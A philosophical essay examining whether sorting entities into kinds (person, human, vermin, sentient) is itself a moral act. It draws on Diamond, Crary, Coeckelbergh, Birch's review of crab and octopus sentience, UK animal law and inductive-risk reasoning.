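# Is classifying entities part of the problem of moral status?

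## Moral status and the sorting of entities

An entity has moral status when it or its interests matter morally for the entity's own sake. Philosophers also call this moral standing or moral considerability. Arguments about abortion, embryo research, farming and the care of people with severe cognitive disabilities depend partly on who or what has moral status, and to what degree. More recently, philosophers have begun to ask the same question about robots and AI systems.

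Arguments about moral status usually run in two steps. People first establish what kind of thing an entity is (an embryo, a dog, a machine) and then work out how they ought to treat it. Defenders of slavery have argued in this way. Aristotle held that some humans lack the capacity for deliberation and foresight and so are slaves by nature. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, recount how defenders of slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often appealed to quasi-scientific theories of race that had no evidence behind them. In each case, the moral conclusion rested on a claim about what kind of being the slave was. One can read this history as a series of factual errors that better evidence would have corrected, or as a sign that the classification was a moral judgment from the start.

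### What the term means

An entity with moral status can itself be wronged. Someone who destroys a painting or a car may wrong its owner but, as DeGrazia and Millum observe in *Moral Status*, does not wrong the object. If dogs have moral status, cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog, whatever its owner feels about it.

The philosopher David DeGrazia breaks the idea into three parts: moral agents have obligations regarding X, X has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. The condition about interests matters more than it may seem to. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* requires only that the entity matter for its own sake, which leaves room for a mountain or an ecosystem. DeGrazia's analysis shuts them out unless somebody can show that they have interests. So two respectable definitions already draw the outer boundary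 in different places. (Some philosophers would drop the term and speak only of interests and obligations; DeGrazia keeps it as shorthand.)

On many views, moral status comes in degrees. Full moral status, which most people grant to adult humans, brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Some philosophers think it also brings strong reasons to aid the being and treat it fairly.

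Moral agency is different from moral status. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and so can have duties, while a moral patient is a being to whom agents owe something. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent.

"Person" is more confusing, because philosophers use the word in two ways. In ethics it usually means a being with full moral status. DeGrazia and Millum, following John Locke, use it descriptively, for a being who understands herself as persisting over time and as having something like a life story. Newborns and birds are not persons in that sense, though newborns surely have moral status. DeGrazia and Millum imagine someone beating an ownerless bird to death where nobody will ever find out. The act is cruel and wrong even though it harms no owner and offends no onlooker, so they conclude that the bird has moral status without being a person.

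Legal personality, the capacity to bear rights or duties in law, matches neither usage. Companies have it, though nobody thinks they can suffer. Clarke and Savulescu note that some jurisdictions treat human foetuses as legal persons, while most secular philosophers do not regard them as persons.

It helps to keep ontological and moral categories apart, because a word like "person" can name either. An ontological category, such as animal, machine or embryo, describes what an entity is, while a moral category, such as moral patient or mere thing, describes what others owe it. Locke's "person" is an ontological category, but "person" as a name for a being with full moral status is a moral one. Someone who shifts between the two senses can show that a foetus has no life story and conclude, without further argument, that it lacks full moral status. It is easy to shift from "machine" to "mere machine"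 in the same way.

### From a property to a status

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, calls the usual route from what a thing is to how people should treat it the properties approach. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set it out as a syllogism:

1. Property P suffices for moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. So entity E has moral status S.

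Now let E be a particular dog and let P be sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them:

1. Sentience suffices for some moral status.
2. This dog is sentient.
3. So this dog has some moral status.

DeGrazia and Millum defend premise 1, the moral premise, by arguing that any sentient being has interests, at least in not suffering, and that nobody has a good reason to ignore a being's interests. Premise 2 is the descriptive premise. Evidence for such premises comes from behaviour, the nervous system and evolutionary function, and it relies on analogy with humans. For example, fish show pain behaviour when a noxious chemical touches their lips, and show less of it after a dose of morphine. Such evidence also counts for dogs if it counts for fish.

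The argument is valid but narrower than people tend to assume. It can establish that an entity has moral status, but not that an entity lacks it. Concluding that an insentient robot or an early embryo has no moral status requires the further premise that sentience is necessary for moral status. DeGrazia and Millum accept that premise, but environmental philosophers who attribute interests to plants do not.

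Classification enters most plainly in the choice of P, since whoever picks a property draws the boundary of a class. Kant picked autonomy, the capacity to set ends by reasoning, and allowed no lower grade of status, so on his view a dog has no moral status. Properties like sentience also come in degrees, so a theory must say how much of the property is enough, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots, Untapped Insights from Africa* describes a test case called Adam, who is not a person on an African relational view but is one on many standard Western views, including Kantian and utilitarian ethics, although nothing about Adam himself changes. These points do not undermine the properties approach, whose defenders put the choice of P in the moral premise because they agree that it is a moral choice.

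If the philosopher Alice Crary is right, a descriptive premise such as "This dog is sentient" has moral content of its own. An observer reaches that premise by hearing a whimper as a sign of pain, and Crary argues that nobody can grasp an animal's expressive behaviour without some understanding of what is important in the life of a creature of that kind. According to the review of her book *Inside Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, importance in a life is partly an ethical notion, so psychological terms have ethical content too. Another review, *Alice Crary, Inside Ethics*, summarises the view she opposes, which starts from value-neutral facts about animals and brings in values only when people apply moral principles to those facts.

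Classification is also involved when people treat an entity as a member of a kind. Most evidence about sentience concerns species, and an observer applies it to a particular dog because it is a dog. Here the kind serves only as evidence, and a scan showing that this dog's brain had never worked would override it. Some philosophers give the kind itself moral weight. Carl Cohen argued that human beings whose disabilities prevent them from performing the moral functions natural to humans remain in the moral community because the issue "is one of kind". McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls this the nature-of-the-kind argument and tests it on a hypothetical case in which original sin is real but God created one woman without it. The argument implies that she deserves Hell along with everyone else, since sinfulness is in the nature of her kind. Most people would expect a just God to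 judge her as an individual.

Anyone who bases moral status on an entity's kind also has to specify which kind counts. Every human being is a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate as well as a member of *Homo sapiens*, and DeGrazia and Millum see no reason to let species alone carry moral weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which gene therapy and interbreeding turn some chimpanzees into a new, intellectually sophisticated species, and one member is born with an impairment that leaves it with the abilities of an ordinary chimpanzee. If status comes from the kind, this animal has a much higher moral status than an ordinary chimpanzee, though the two differ only in their species classification. That result is very hard to defend if "species" means a biological lineage.

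### Individualists and relationalists

Opponents of the nature-of-the-kind argument often call themselves moral individualists. James Rachels, who used the label for his own position, held that how others may treat an individual depends on that individual's particular characteristics, not on group memberships. In McMahan's version, only intrinsic properties can confer status, because only they give reasons to every moral agent, while a tie such as parenthood gives special reasons to the parent. He grants that sentient beings form a group, but on the individualist view their status comes from sentience, and membership in the group adds nothing. Individualism implies that a chimpanzee and a human being with a profound cognitive impairment have the same status if they have the same relevant capacities, which most people vehemently reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's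 *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, accounts based on individual attributes are the main source of the claim that some human beings lack full moral status.

Relationalists, chiefly Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, think the syllogism gets the order backwards. On their account, people first respond to another being as one who counts, or fail to, and afterwards "find" in it the properties that justify the response. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) points to elderly people who stroke and talk to Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal. Owners of robot pets usually know that they have a machine. On the properties approach, their behaviour can only be a mistake. Coeckelbergh prefers to ask how the robot comes to appear to them as something more, and what in their language and social life makes that possible. This goes further than saying that a special relationship,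 such as being someone's child, gives a being its status, because such a relationship can replace P and leave the syllogism intact.

Crary belongs to neither camp. Like relationalists, she rejects the neutral starting point, but she bases moral standing on being a human or an animal of some kind, and considers that standing objective.

### Four claims that run together

In a few pages of his 2013 paper, Coeckelbergh states that the term "machines" is normatively loaded, that moral status is constructed, and that even the word "animal" is an abstraction and hence a "violation". These are separate claims, and a further claim about harm often accompanies them. A person can accept any one of the four while rejecting the others.

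The non-neutrality claim is that deciding what kind of thing an entity is involves moral judgement. Someone who describes a laboratory mouse as distressed, for example, has already said that its life is going badly in some respect. Crary accepts this claim but denies that anyone's practices create the mouse's moral status, because she thinks ethically loaded descriptions can be objectively accurate. Someone who agreed with her, and also thought that accurate sorting wrongs nobody and changes nobody's conduct, would hold only the non-neutrality claim. The best support for the claim would be cases in which people agree on every neutral fact but cannot say what the entity is until they settle a moral question. The claim would be seriously weakened if facts about nerve receptors, reflexes and learned avoidance could establish whether the dog has P, leaving all the values in the moral premise.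 Showing that moral concern prompted the enquiry does little to support the claim, since a chemist may test drinking water for lead because she worries about children without making "lead" a moral term.

According to the construction claim, people's practices of classifying and ascribing produce moral status, wholly or partly. On this view, a robot seal could acquire a claim to gentle handling because the residents of a care home speak of it and treat it as a companion. The construction claim can be true even if the descriptions people use to classify entities are not value-laden. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, for example, grounds the relevant rights in actual joint commitments. The parties to such a commitment could pick out the beneficiaries by a neutral test, such as a DNA sample, and still create the rights by committing themselves. This need not leave anyone worse off or give anyone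 a complaint about the test.

Historical variation is weaker evidence than it seems that moral status is constructed, because it may show only that people have held different beliefs about status. Supporting the claim requires cases in which the ascribed status changes, the entity stays the same, and neither practice is mistaken. Clarke and Savulescu offer a counterexample when they argue that slave-owning societies ought to have treated all ordinary adult humans as equals because such humans in fact have equal status. If that is true, the status of enslaved people did not depend on anyone ascribing it.

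On one view, placing an entity in a category can wrong it even if no further harm follows. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, the philosopher Rima Basu holds that a waiter wrongs a diner by believing, on the basis of the diner's race, that he tips badly. She also asks what to say if the diner does in fact tip badly. "Bad tipper" can have a neutral definition, the diner's moral status is never in question, and the waiter may serve him as well as anyone else.

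To test the claim that classification can itself wrong an entity, one has to remove everything else from such a case. *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* separates the belief from the racist attitudes that may cause it and the actions that may result from it, either of which could wrong the person. The claim has support only if some complaint remains that concerns neither the attitudes nor the actions. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of construction, on which an entity has no moral status until somebody ascribes it, because the entity would have no standing before then to complain of being left out.

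The remaining claim is that classification harms some entities by changing how people perceive and treat them. This claim is largely empirical. McMahan gives an example when he argues that partiality towards the human species encourages people to treat animals' interests as insignificant. He can argue this while holding that species membership is purely biological, that moral status depends on intrinsic properties, and that calling a pig a pig does it no injustice.

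The most direct evidence that classification causes harm would come from experiments that vary the label and hold the entity fixed, or from records of treatment that worsened after a reclassification. If bad treatment regularly came first and the label followed as an excuse, that would count against the claim. An assessment should also count the benefits, since species partiality protects human beings with profound cognitive impairments. McMahan concludes that this partiality does more harm than good, a conclusion that depends on comparing the number of these people with the far larger number of animals that suffer from it.

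## Can a description of what an entity is be morally neutral?

The properties approach needs a descriptive premise that people can check before they agree about morality. They cannot do this if the key word in the premise already contains a judgment about how to treat the entity. It is easy to argue that "person" contains such a judgment, and harder to argue that "human being" and "animal" do. "Sentient" is the hardest case because it seems to describe a plain matter of fact.

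### Words that describe and commend

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke defined a person as a thinking being aware of itself over time. Later in the same chapter he called the word "a forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit", where "forensic" means belonging to the courts. Locke wanted to know whom one may justly reward or punish for a past action, and he answered that it is whoever is conscious of having done it. If Socrates awake is not conscious of what Socrates asleep was thinking, he wrote, then punishing the waking man for the sleeper's thoughts would be like punishing someone for what his twin did.

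A moral purpose therefore guided Locke's definition, though the definition mentions only thought and self-awareness. Locke was asking who can answer for an action, which is a question about moral agency, not moral status. A philosopher who applies his test in a debate about killing uses it for a purpose Locke did not design it for.

When "person" means a being with full moral status, calling a being a person cannot be evidence that it has that status. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether to go on feeding a patient who will never regain consciousness, and one argues that they must because the patient is a person. If she means that the patient has full moral status, she is restating her conclusion, and if she means that the patient is self-aware, her premise is probably false. Her argument seems strong only if we don't distinguish these two meanings.

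Philosophers call words such as "brutal" and "courageous" thick terms because they describe and evaluate at the same time. Someone who calls a rescue courageous reports that the rescuer faced danger for a good reason, and also praises her. Philosophers disagree about whether one can separate the report from the praise. John McDowell argued that a person who could not see the point of the praise would be unable to work out which new actions the word fits. "Person" in its moral sense is not neutral either, but it is easier than "courageous" to replace with a descriptive term, because Locke has already supplied one. A writer who worries about circularity can use "self-aware being" instead and argue separately that self-aware beings have full moral status.

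### Human beings, animals and pets

Cora Diamond thinks that no such substitution would work for "human being". Her paper *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) replies to Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who defend animals by pointing to capacities that animals share with people. Singer holds that everyone should give equal consideration to the interests of any being that has them, and that having interests depends only on being able to suffer and enjoy things. Diamond was a vegetarian and thought doubts about animal pain were mostly out of place, but she objected to the argument's starting point.

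Diamond's main example is the human dead. People do not eat them, even when someone has died in a car accident and the flesh would be good to eat. A corpse cannot suffer, so its capacities do not explain the refusal. The thought of being eaten after death would certainly distress the living, but Diamond thinks this is because of what it is to eat a dead person. A vegetarian who relies on Singer's argument has no objection to eating a cow killed by lightning. In Diamond's view, the argument treats cows and people alike only by leaving out something important about people. The same omission occurs when someone tries to explain by capacities alone why a two-day-old child should have a funeral and a puppy should not.

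On Diamond's account, giving each other names, burying the dead and recognising duties to one another all help to form the concept "human being". People do not first discover what human beings are and then adopt these practices. She writes that people learn the concept partly by sitting at a table where "WE eat THEM". Diamond separates the many differences between humans and animals from *the* difference. Studies of Washoe, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught some sign language, can show that the differences are smaller than most people thought, but they cannot show this of *the* difference, because people formed that idea while knowing perfectly well how similar humans and animals are.

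One worry is that the same reasoning would have protected slavery, since children in a slave society also learn who is a slave by seeing who serves and who sits. Diamond raises this worry herself, and suggests that the notion of a slave depends on withdrawing from someone part of the response that belongs to recognising a human being, such as a full name or an ancestry that counts for something. A hard-headed slaveholder may think his neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think him mad if he had freed his cows.

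The answer is good, but it limits what Diamond has shown. Her slaveholder recognises the slave as a human being and understands why someone might free him, yet accepts no duty to do so. Applying the concept commits him to seeing the point of a moral response, but not to making the moral judgement. The way people learn a word also doesn't settle what it means. A child may learn "poison" from shouts and slapped hands, but a toxicologist can still determine by laboratory tests which substances are poisonous.

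A biologist can also identify a corpse as *Homo sapiens* from its DNA. Diamond would reply that nobody consults this biological concept when refusing to eat the dead, and she is surely right. But then "human being" has a nearly neutral biological sense and a richer sense that is not neutral. "Person" has a similar pair of senses, though its richer sense is easier to give up. Gleeson (2008), in *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond*, draws on Diamond's paper to reject the common view among philosophers that being human plays no important role in moral thinking.

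Alice Crary's *Inside Ethics* extends her point about hearing a whimper as pain to the categories themselves, and concludes that being human, or being an animal of some kind, is morally important in itself. The argument is weakest where it moves from what matters in a creature's life to what matters morally. A botanist needs some idea of what is good for an oak to describe one as diseased, but makes no moral judgement in doing so. Crary can answer that minds are different, because reading an expression takes sympathy as well as knowledge of how an organism stays alive. Perhaps it does in practice, but a skilled bully also reads expressions, and uses them to learn how to hurt someone.

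More recent work is about narrower categories. In *Pets, Patients and Practical Reasoning*, Linder (2026) imagines a veterinarian who meets three rabbits in one day: her daughter's pet, a patient at her clinic and a pest damaging her vegetable beds. The rabbits have the same capacities and can suffer in the same ways, so a moral individualist like Rachels would say that they deserve equal consideration. Linder agrees that the labels do not determine which treatment is justified, but he argues that they matter because the veterinarian can understand her work as her own only if she sees animals as patients. On this view, the category "patient" has a place in her moral life, but the rabbit in the clinic does not have a higher moral status than the one in the garden.

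The same distinctions do affect protection in British law. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* explains that the Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers wild animals only while people hold or restrain them, or after they escape from captivity. The Act therefore always protects a rabbit that is a pet or a patient, but protects a wild rabbit in a garden only once it is trapped.

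"Pet" and "patient" describe relationships that an outsider can check by asking who feeds the rabbit and who brought it to the clinic. But two neighbours could agree on how many lettuces the rabbit has eaten and still disagree about whether it is a "pest", because they disagree about whether eating lettuces is reason enough to get rid of it. Diamond makes a similar observation about "vermin", a word that people sometimes use to exclude an animal from the class of fellow creatures. "Pest" and "vermin" support the non-neutrality claim more clearly than any other ordinary names for animals.

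### Deciding who suffers

"Sentient" seems more morally neutral than "vermin", because whether a lobster feels anything in boiling water appears to be a question about the lobster. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014) argue in *Facing Animals* that leaving this question to scientists makes it look more neutral than it is.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel begin with the problem of other minds, which is that nobody can observe another being's suffering directly, so every inference that a being suffers is open to challenge. When a lobster makes a noise in the pot, someone has to decide whether the noise expresses pain or is a reflex, and how complex a nervous system must be before pain is possible. Since people grant moral standing to beings that suffer, whoever answers these questions also decides which beings have it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel describe this as a cut between "who" and "what", a contrast they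 borrow from Jacques Derrida. They conclude that the decision about suffering is "already a moral act", and that ethicists overlook it because their work starts after someone has made that decision.

The argument depends on two meanings of "decide". A jury decides whether the defendant was in the house, and its decision may send him to prison, but it doesn't change whether he was there. In a footnote, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel mention a writer who asked the editors of the *Chicago Manual of Style* whether a zombie takes "who" or "that". The editors replied that the writer could choose how much humanity to give it. That answer is right for zombies because they are fictional, so there is nothing to find out. But whether a lobster feels the boiling water doesn't depend on which pronoun people use for it.

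Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's case is stronger when the evidence is inconclusive. Jurors who remain unsure must still return a verdict, and how sure they should be before convicting depends on how bad it is to convict an innocent person. Similarly, if scientists can never be certain about lobsters, somebody still has to choose how to treat them.

### Crabs, lobsters and octopuses in British law

In 2020, the British government asked a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to assess the evidence for sentience in two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps). *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on over 300 scientific studies.

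They set out eight criteria for sentience. Four concern the nervous system. The animal has nociceptors (receptors that respond to damaging stimuli such as extreme heat), brain regions that integrate information from different senses, and nerve pathways connecting the two, and painkillers or its own neurotransmitters alter its responses in a way that fits with pain. The other four concern behaviour. The animal weighs a threat against a possible reward, protects or tends the injured part of its body, learns to avoid harmful stimuli and, when injured, seeks out a painkiller or anaesthetic. In one of the studies they reviewed, Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses and recorded continuing activity in the nerves between arm and brain until a local anaesthetic stopped it.

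No single criterion is conclusive, so Birch and colleagues gave a confidence level for each criterion in each group of animals and counted how many criteria the group met with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amounted to "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six to "strong", three or four to "substantial" and two to "some". With one or none, sentience was "unknown or unlikely".

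| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade on the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps (the main farmed kind) | 1 | Unknown or unlikely |
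| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown or unlikely |

The scheme is a rule of thumb, and the review's text lists caridean shrimps under "substantial" although their count is two. A low count mostly reflects a lack of research. The team was never highly confident that a group failed a criterion. A later assessment by several of the same researchers, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, raised squid to five criteria and left nautiluses at one.

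Despite these differences, Birch and colleagues recommended that the law regard all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient. Most of what scientists know about pain in mammals comes from a few species, such as the laboratory rat, but nobody withholds protection from other mammals until someone has studied them. The team thought the same standard should apply to invertebrates. They also argued that a law protecting true crabs but not lobsters would confuse people and would base a legal boundary on which species happen to live well in laboratories. They called "decapod crustacean" a good category "for legislative purposes" and noted that Swiss law uses a narrower one, which covers only decapods that walk.

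Lord Benyon's amendment to the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021) added cephalopods and decapods to the definition of "animal", and the Act received Royal Assent on 28 April 2022. Under the heading *Supplementary and general*, the Act defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod and any decapod, and it lets ministers add further invertebrates by regulation. The definition omits the grades. According to the campaign group Surge's *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry*, the minister Zac Goldsmith announced that "the science is now clear" that decapods and cephalopods can feel pain. The science was not clear for penaeid shrimps, though there was a reasonable case for covering them.

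The definition applies only to that Act. A crab is an animal under the Sentience Act but not under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers vertebrates. The law on animal experiments protects octopuses but not crabs, so a researcher can carry out a painful procedure on a crab without the licence or ethical review that the same procedure on an octopus would require. Fish are animals under zoo licensing law, but the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons interprets the law on veterinary surgery as excluding them. Nobody thinks these differences reflect changes in Parliament's view of biology. The Animal Sentience Committee, which the 2022 Act created, calls them scientifically unjustifiable and wants every sentient animal to have equivalent protection. Equivalent protection is a moral principle that studies of crabs could not establish.

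### The price of a mistake

Birch and colleagues acknowledge that an animal could meet all eight criteria and feel nothing. They think certainty is too much to demand when the risks to welfare are severe. British officials reasoned the same way in 1993, when they extended the law on animal experiments to the common octopus. The chairman of their advisory committee wrote that the evidence allowed no certain conclusion about pain in cephalopods, and recommended giving the octopus the benefit of the doubt.

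Philosophers of science call the problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they do this. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he argued that we would want far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

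A little arithmetic makes the point precise. Let p be the probability that an animal is sentient. Let H be the cost of wrongly excluding it from protection and C the cost of wrongly including it. Exclusion does damage only if the animal is sentient, so its expected cost is pH. Inclusion is a mistake only if the animal is not sentient, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Including the animal is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

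**p > C / (C + H)**

Suppose two officials both put the probability of sentience in penaeid shrimps at 0.2, an invented figure. One thinks wrongly excluding the shrimps would be nine times as bad as wrongly including them. With C at 1 and H at 9, her threshold is 1/10, so she includes them, since the expected loss is 1.8 from exclusion and 0.8 from inclusion. The other official agrees with her about the shrimps themselves but considers the two mistakes equally bad, so his threshold is 1/2 and he excludes them.

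Protecting an animal imposes burdens even when the animal turns out to be sentient. The formula allows for this if H is the net loss from exclusion, meaning the harm that protection would have prevented minus the burdens it would have imposed.

The threshold probability of sentience also depends on the proposed measure. Shrimp farmers in many countries cut off the eyestalks of breeding females to make them produce eggs sooner. Birch and colleagues suspected that nobody in Britain did this, because the two British shrimp hatcheries they knew of imported their young. A British ban would therefore cost almost nothing. If wrongly refusing the ban would be 99 times as bad as wrongly imposing it, the break-even point is a 1% probability of sentience. Closing the shrimp farms would cost much more and would need a higher probability. A single list of sentient animals doesn't show these differences,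 which may be why the team combined a broad recommendation on the law with separate advice on each commercial practice.

If H is large enough, the formula's threshold falls close to zero, and even a slight chance of sentience in insects or plants would be enough to include them. People who apply the formula therefore need a rule for when a possibility is serious enough to count. Birch and colleagues offer part of one when they warn against assuming sentience in animals that researchers have repeatedly and carefully tested with little or no result. The formula also needs a probability, and their grades are not probabilities. "Low confidence" in their scheme means that the evidence is thin, which leaves open whether sentience is likely.

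Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about how probable something is. The graded table is close to what Jeffrey proposed, but someone still has to decide what counts as "high confidence", which Birch and colleagues define as being convinced although some room for reasonable doubt remains.

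Heather Douglas later pointed out that such choices arise well before the final conclusion. In one example, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and reported different numbers of tumours. Someone who has to say whether a crab is tending a wound or merely twitching faces a similar choice. Douglas also argued that values may affect how much evidence is enough but must never count as evidence. For example, a restaurant owner's dislike of new regulations is not evidence that lobsters feel no pain.

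### What an individualist can grant

Singer, Rachels and McMahan could accept nearly all of this. A discovery can have moral consequences without being a moral judgement. A breath test may determine whether a driver loses her licence, but the amount of alcohol in her breath is not a moral matter. Legislators chose what to measure and where to set the limit, but neither choice changed how much alcohol was in her breath. Similarly, the discovery that crabs feel pain may oblige cooks to change how they kill them, because cooks already have a duty to avoid causing needless pain.

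British law on killing animals works this way. The regulations on welfare at the time of killing already prohibited causing animals, including invertebrates, "avoidable" pain, distress or suffering. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes a letter to the Welsh Government arguing that boiling crustaceans alive is already illegal, because it can take several minutes, humane alternatives exist, and the law now recognises that the animals are sentient. The norm already existed, and only a fact about lobsters was missing. Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare* reports that ministers in England had reached the same view in December 2025, when they promised guidance stating that live boiling is not an acceptable method of killing. Neve, in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*, quotes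 a similar statement from the Welsh Government.

People also disagree in the ways an individualist would expect. Two biologists with the same moral outlook can disagree about whether fish feel pain. Some biologists do disagree about this, because fish have nothing that closely resembles the neocortex, the part of the human brain most closely linked to experience. A fisherman and an animal rights campaigner may agree that a crab suffers when someone tears off its claws, but disagree about whether to stop doing it. Both disagreements would be hard to have if "sentient" contained a moral verdict. The torturer is an even clearer case, because he needs to know that his victim is in pain and means by "pain" what everyone else means.

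The individualist's best argument is probably that critics of a society's boundaries need facts that do not depend on those boundaries. LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023) notes that into the 1980s many surgeons believed that babies could not feel pain and rarely gave them anaesthetics, taking their screaming and writhing for reflexes. Critics could say that the surgeons were wrong about babies. If calling babies sentient were just a way of admitting them to the moral community, the critics could have said only that they would have drawn the line elsewhere, which would describe the surgeons' mistake poorly.

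Diamond denied that anyone can point to a thing, "whatever concepts it may fall under", and move from its capacity to suffer to a duty not to make it suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found this so clearly false that he thought she could not mean it literally. But Diamond is disputing the moral premise that suffering matters wherever it occurs. Even if she is right, "this crab can suffer" can still be a neutral description, and she treats animal pain roughly this way in the rest of her paper.

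The individualist's reply succeeds for the content of "sentient", meaning what must be true of an animal for the word to apply. It fails for the content of "vermin", and whether it succeeds for "person" and "human being" depends on the sense the speaker intends. The reply does not extend to the choice of a category. The law could have sorted animals by intelligence or by their value to fisheries, and people who sort them by sentience do so because they think feelings matter morally. Birch and colleagues defined sentience broadly, then focused on pain, distress and harm because these are especially important in animal welfare law. Fairness and convenience were also part of the reason for choosing "decapod" over "true crab".

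Setting the threshold for applying a category requires moral judgement as long as the evidence leaves room for doubt. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that classifying penaeid shrimps as sentient is a moral act, but it is moral because it means acting on so little evidence, not because of what the word "sentient" means. New experiments could make sentience in these shrimps much more or less probable without changing how probable it should have to be before the law protects them. A cheap device for stunning shrimps at sea would lower that threshold by making protection less expensive, but it would not change how uncertain we are about whether shrimps feel anything.

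## Is moral status found or made by those who ascribe it?

Crabs acquired a legal status in 2022 because Parliament passed an Act, and they would lose it if Parliament repealed the Act. Nobody thinks Parliament discovered a status that crabs already had. Moral status seems different, because most people who think it is wrong to boil a crab alive think it was just as wrong in 2021. If the construction claim is true, moral status is more like legal status than they suppose.

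People use moral judgement to decide which shrimps to protect, but this does not establish that moral status is made by those who ascribe it. An official can rely on her moral judgement when she sets a threshold and still believe that shrimps matter, or don't, whatever she decides. Mark Coeckelbergh has given two arguments for going further. One concerns the conditions under which people ascribe moral status, and the other, published in 2023, concerns what people do with words.

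### The conditions of ascription

Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) is about the "conditions of possibility" of ascribing moral status. The phrase comes from Kant and means what must already be in place before anyone can do this. Coeckelbergh lists language, society and culture, nature and the body, materials and technology, religion, and history and space. These conditions also limit which ascriptions people can make.

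In the care home with the robot seal, many things have influenced how the seal appears to a resident by the time she wonders whether it matters. The staff already have the words "machine" and "it" for such things, and perhaps "companion". Other residents may encourage someone's attachment to the seal or mock it. An engineer designed the seal to react to stroking. The residents grew up in a culture that, according to Coeckelbergh, still divides the world much as Descartes did, with the human soul on one side and bodies, animals and machines on the other. The seal also spends the night in a bedroom, while the hoists stay in a storeroom.

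Coeckelbergh's argument from these conditions has roughly this form:

1. Whoever ascribes moral status does so within a language, a society, a technology, and a religious and spatial order.
2. These conditions shape how the entity appears to that person.
3. Nobody has access to the entity apart from some appearance of it.
4. So the entity's moral status is not independent of those who ascribe it.

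Premise 1 is hard to deny, and premise 2 is often true, though "shape" could mean anything from a slight influence to complete control. Premise 3 could mean that people find out about things only by seeing, touching, measuring and describing them, or, more strongly, that doing so never reveals what the things themselves are like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh seem to intend the stronger claim when they write that the thing in itself is "forever inaccessible". But that claim would make a crab's nerves as inaccessible as its moral status, so it gives no more reason to think that people make the moral status than that they make the nerves.

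Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises limit only what people can know. In the 1840s many doctors thought that foul air caused cholera. Their vocabulary, their instruments and the layout of their cities all shaped how the disease appeared to them, and they had access to it only through some appearance. The disease still came from a bacterium, usually in the water, and it killed patients whatever their doctors believed.

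In his 2013 paper on machines, Coeckelbergh writes that an entity's status "is not independent from human subjectivity", and then explains that its *appearance* depends on human thinking and on a particular culture and period. He is right if "status" means the status an entity appears to have, but he needs another premise to show that the status it actually has also depends on human subjectivity.

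He supplies a premise when he writes that what matters morally is how the entity appears. This premise makes the argument valid, but anyone who thinks that people find moral status rather than make it will reject the premise. Sometimes a patient wakes during surgery while a drug still paralyses her muscles. She appears to feel nothing, but what matters morally is that she is in pain.

Coeckelbergh turns to appearances mainly because of the problem of other minds and a similar doubt about which property confers moral status. Later in the same paper he rejects the demand for certainty as a legacy of Descartes, and says that people who live with other beings already know a good deal about them, much of it tacitly. This is sensible, but if knowledge does not require certainty, a biologist studying crabs does not need certainty either, and the sceptical objection to the properties approach becomes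 much weaker.

One can also read the book more cautiously. *Mark Coeckelbergh* (Gunkel, 2013), a review of the book, quotes a passage in which Coeckelbergh denies that he is offering "an alternative moral ontology". Coeckelbergh wants to know under what conditions an entity *appears* to have a certain moral status. On this reading he commits no fallacy, but he also does not claim that moral status is constructed. Yet *Is it time for robot rights?* (Müller, 2021) quotes another passage, in which Coeckelbergh asks who constructs moral status and answers, "We humans do", so he seems to want both the cautious position and the construction claim.

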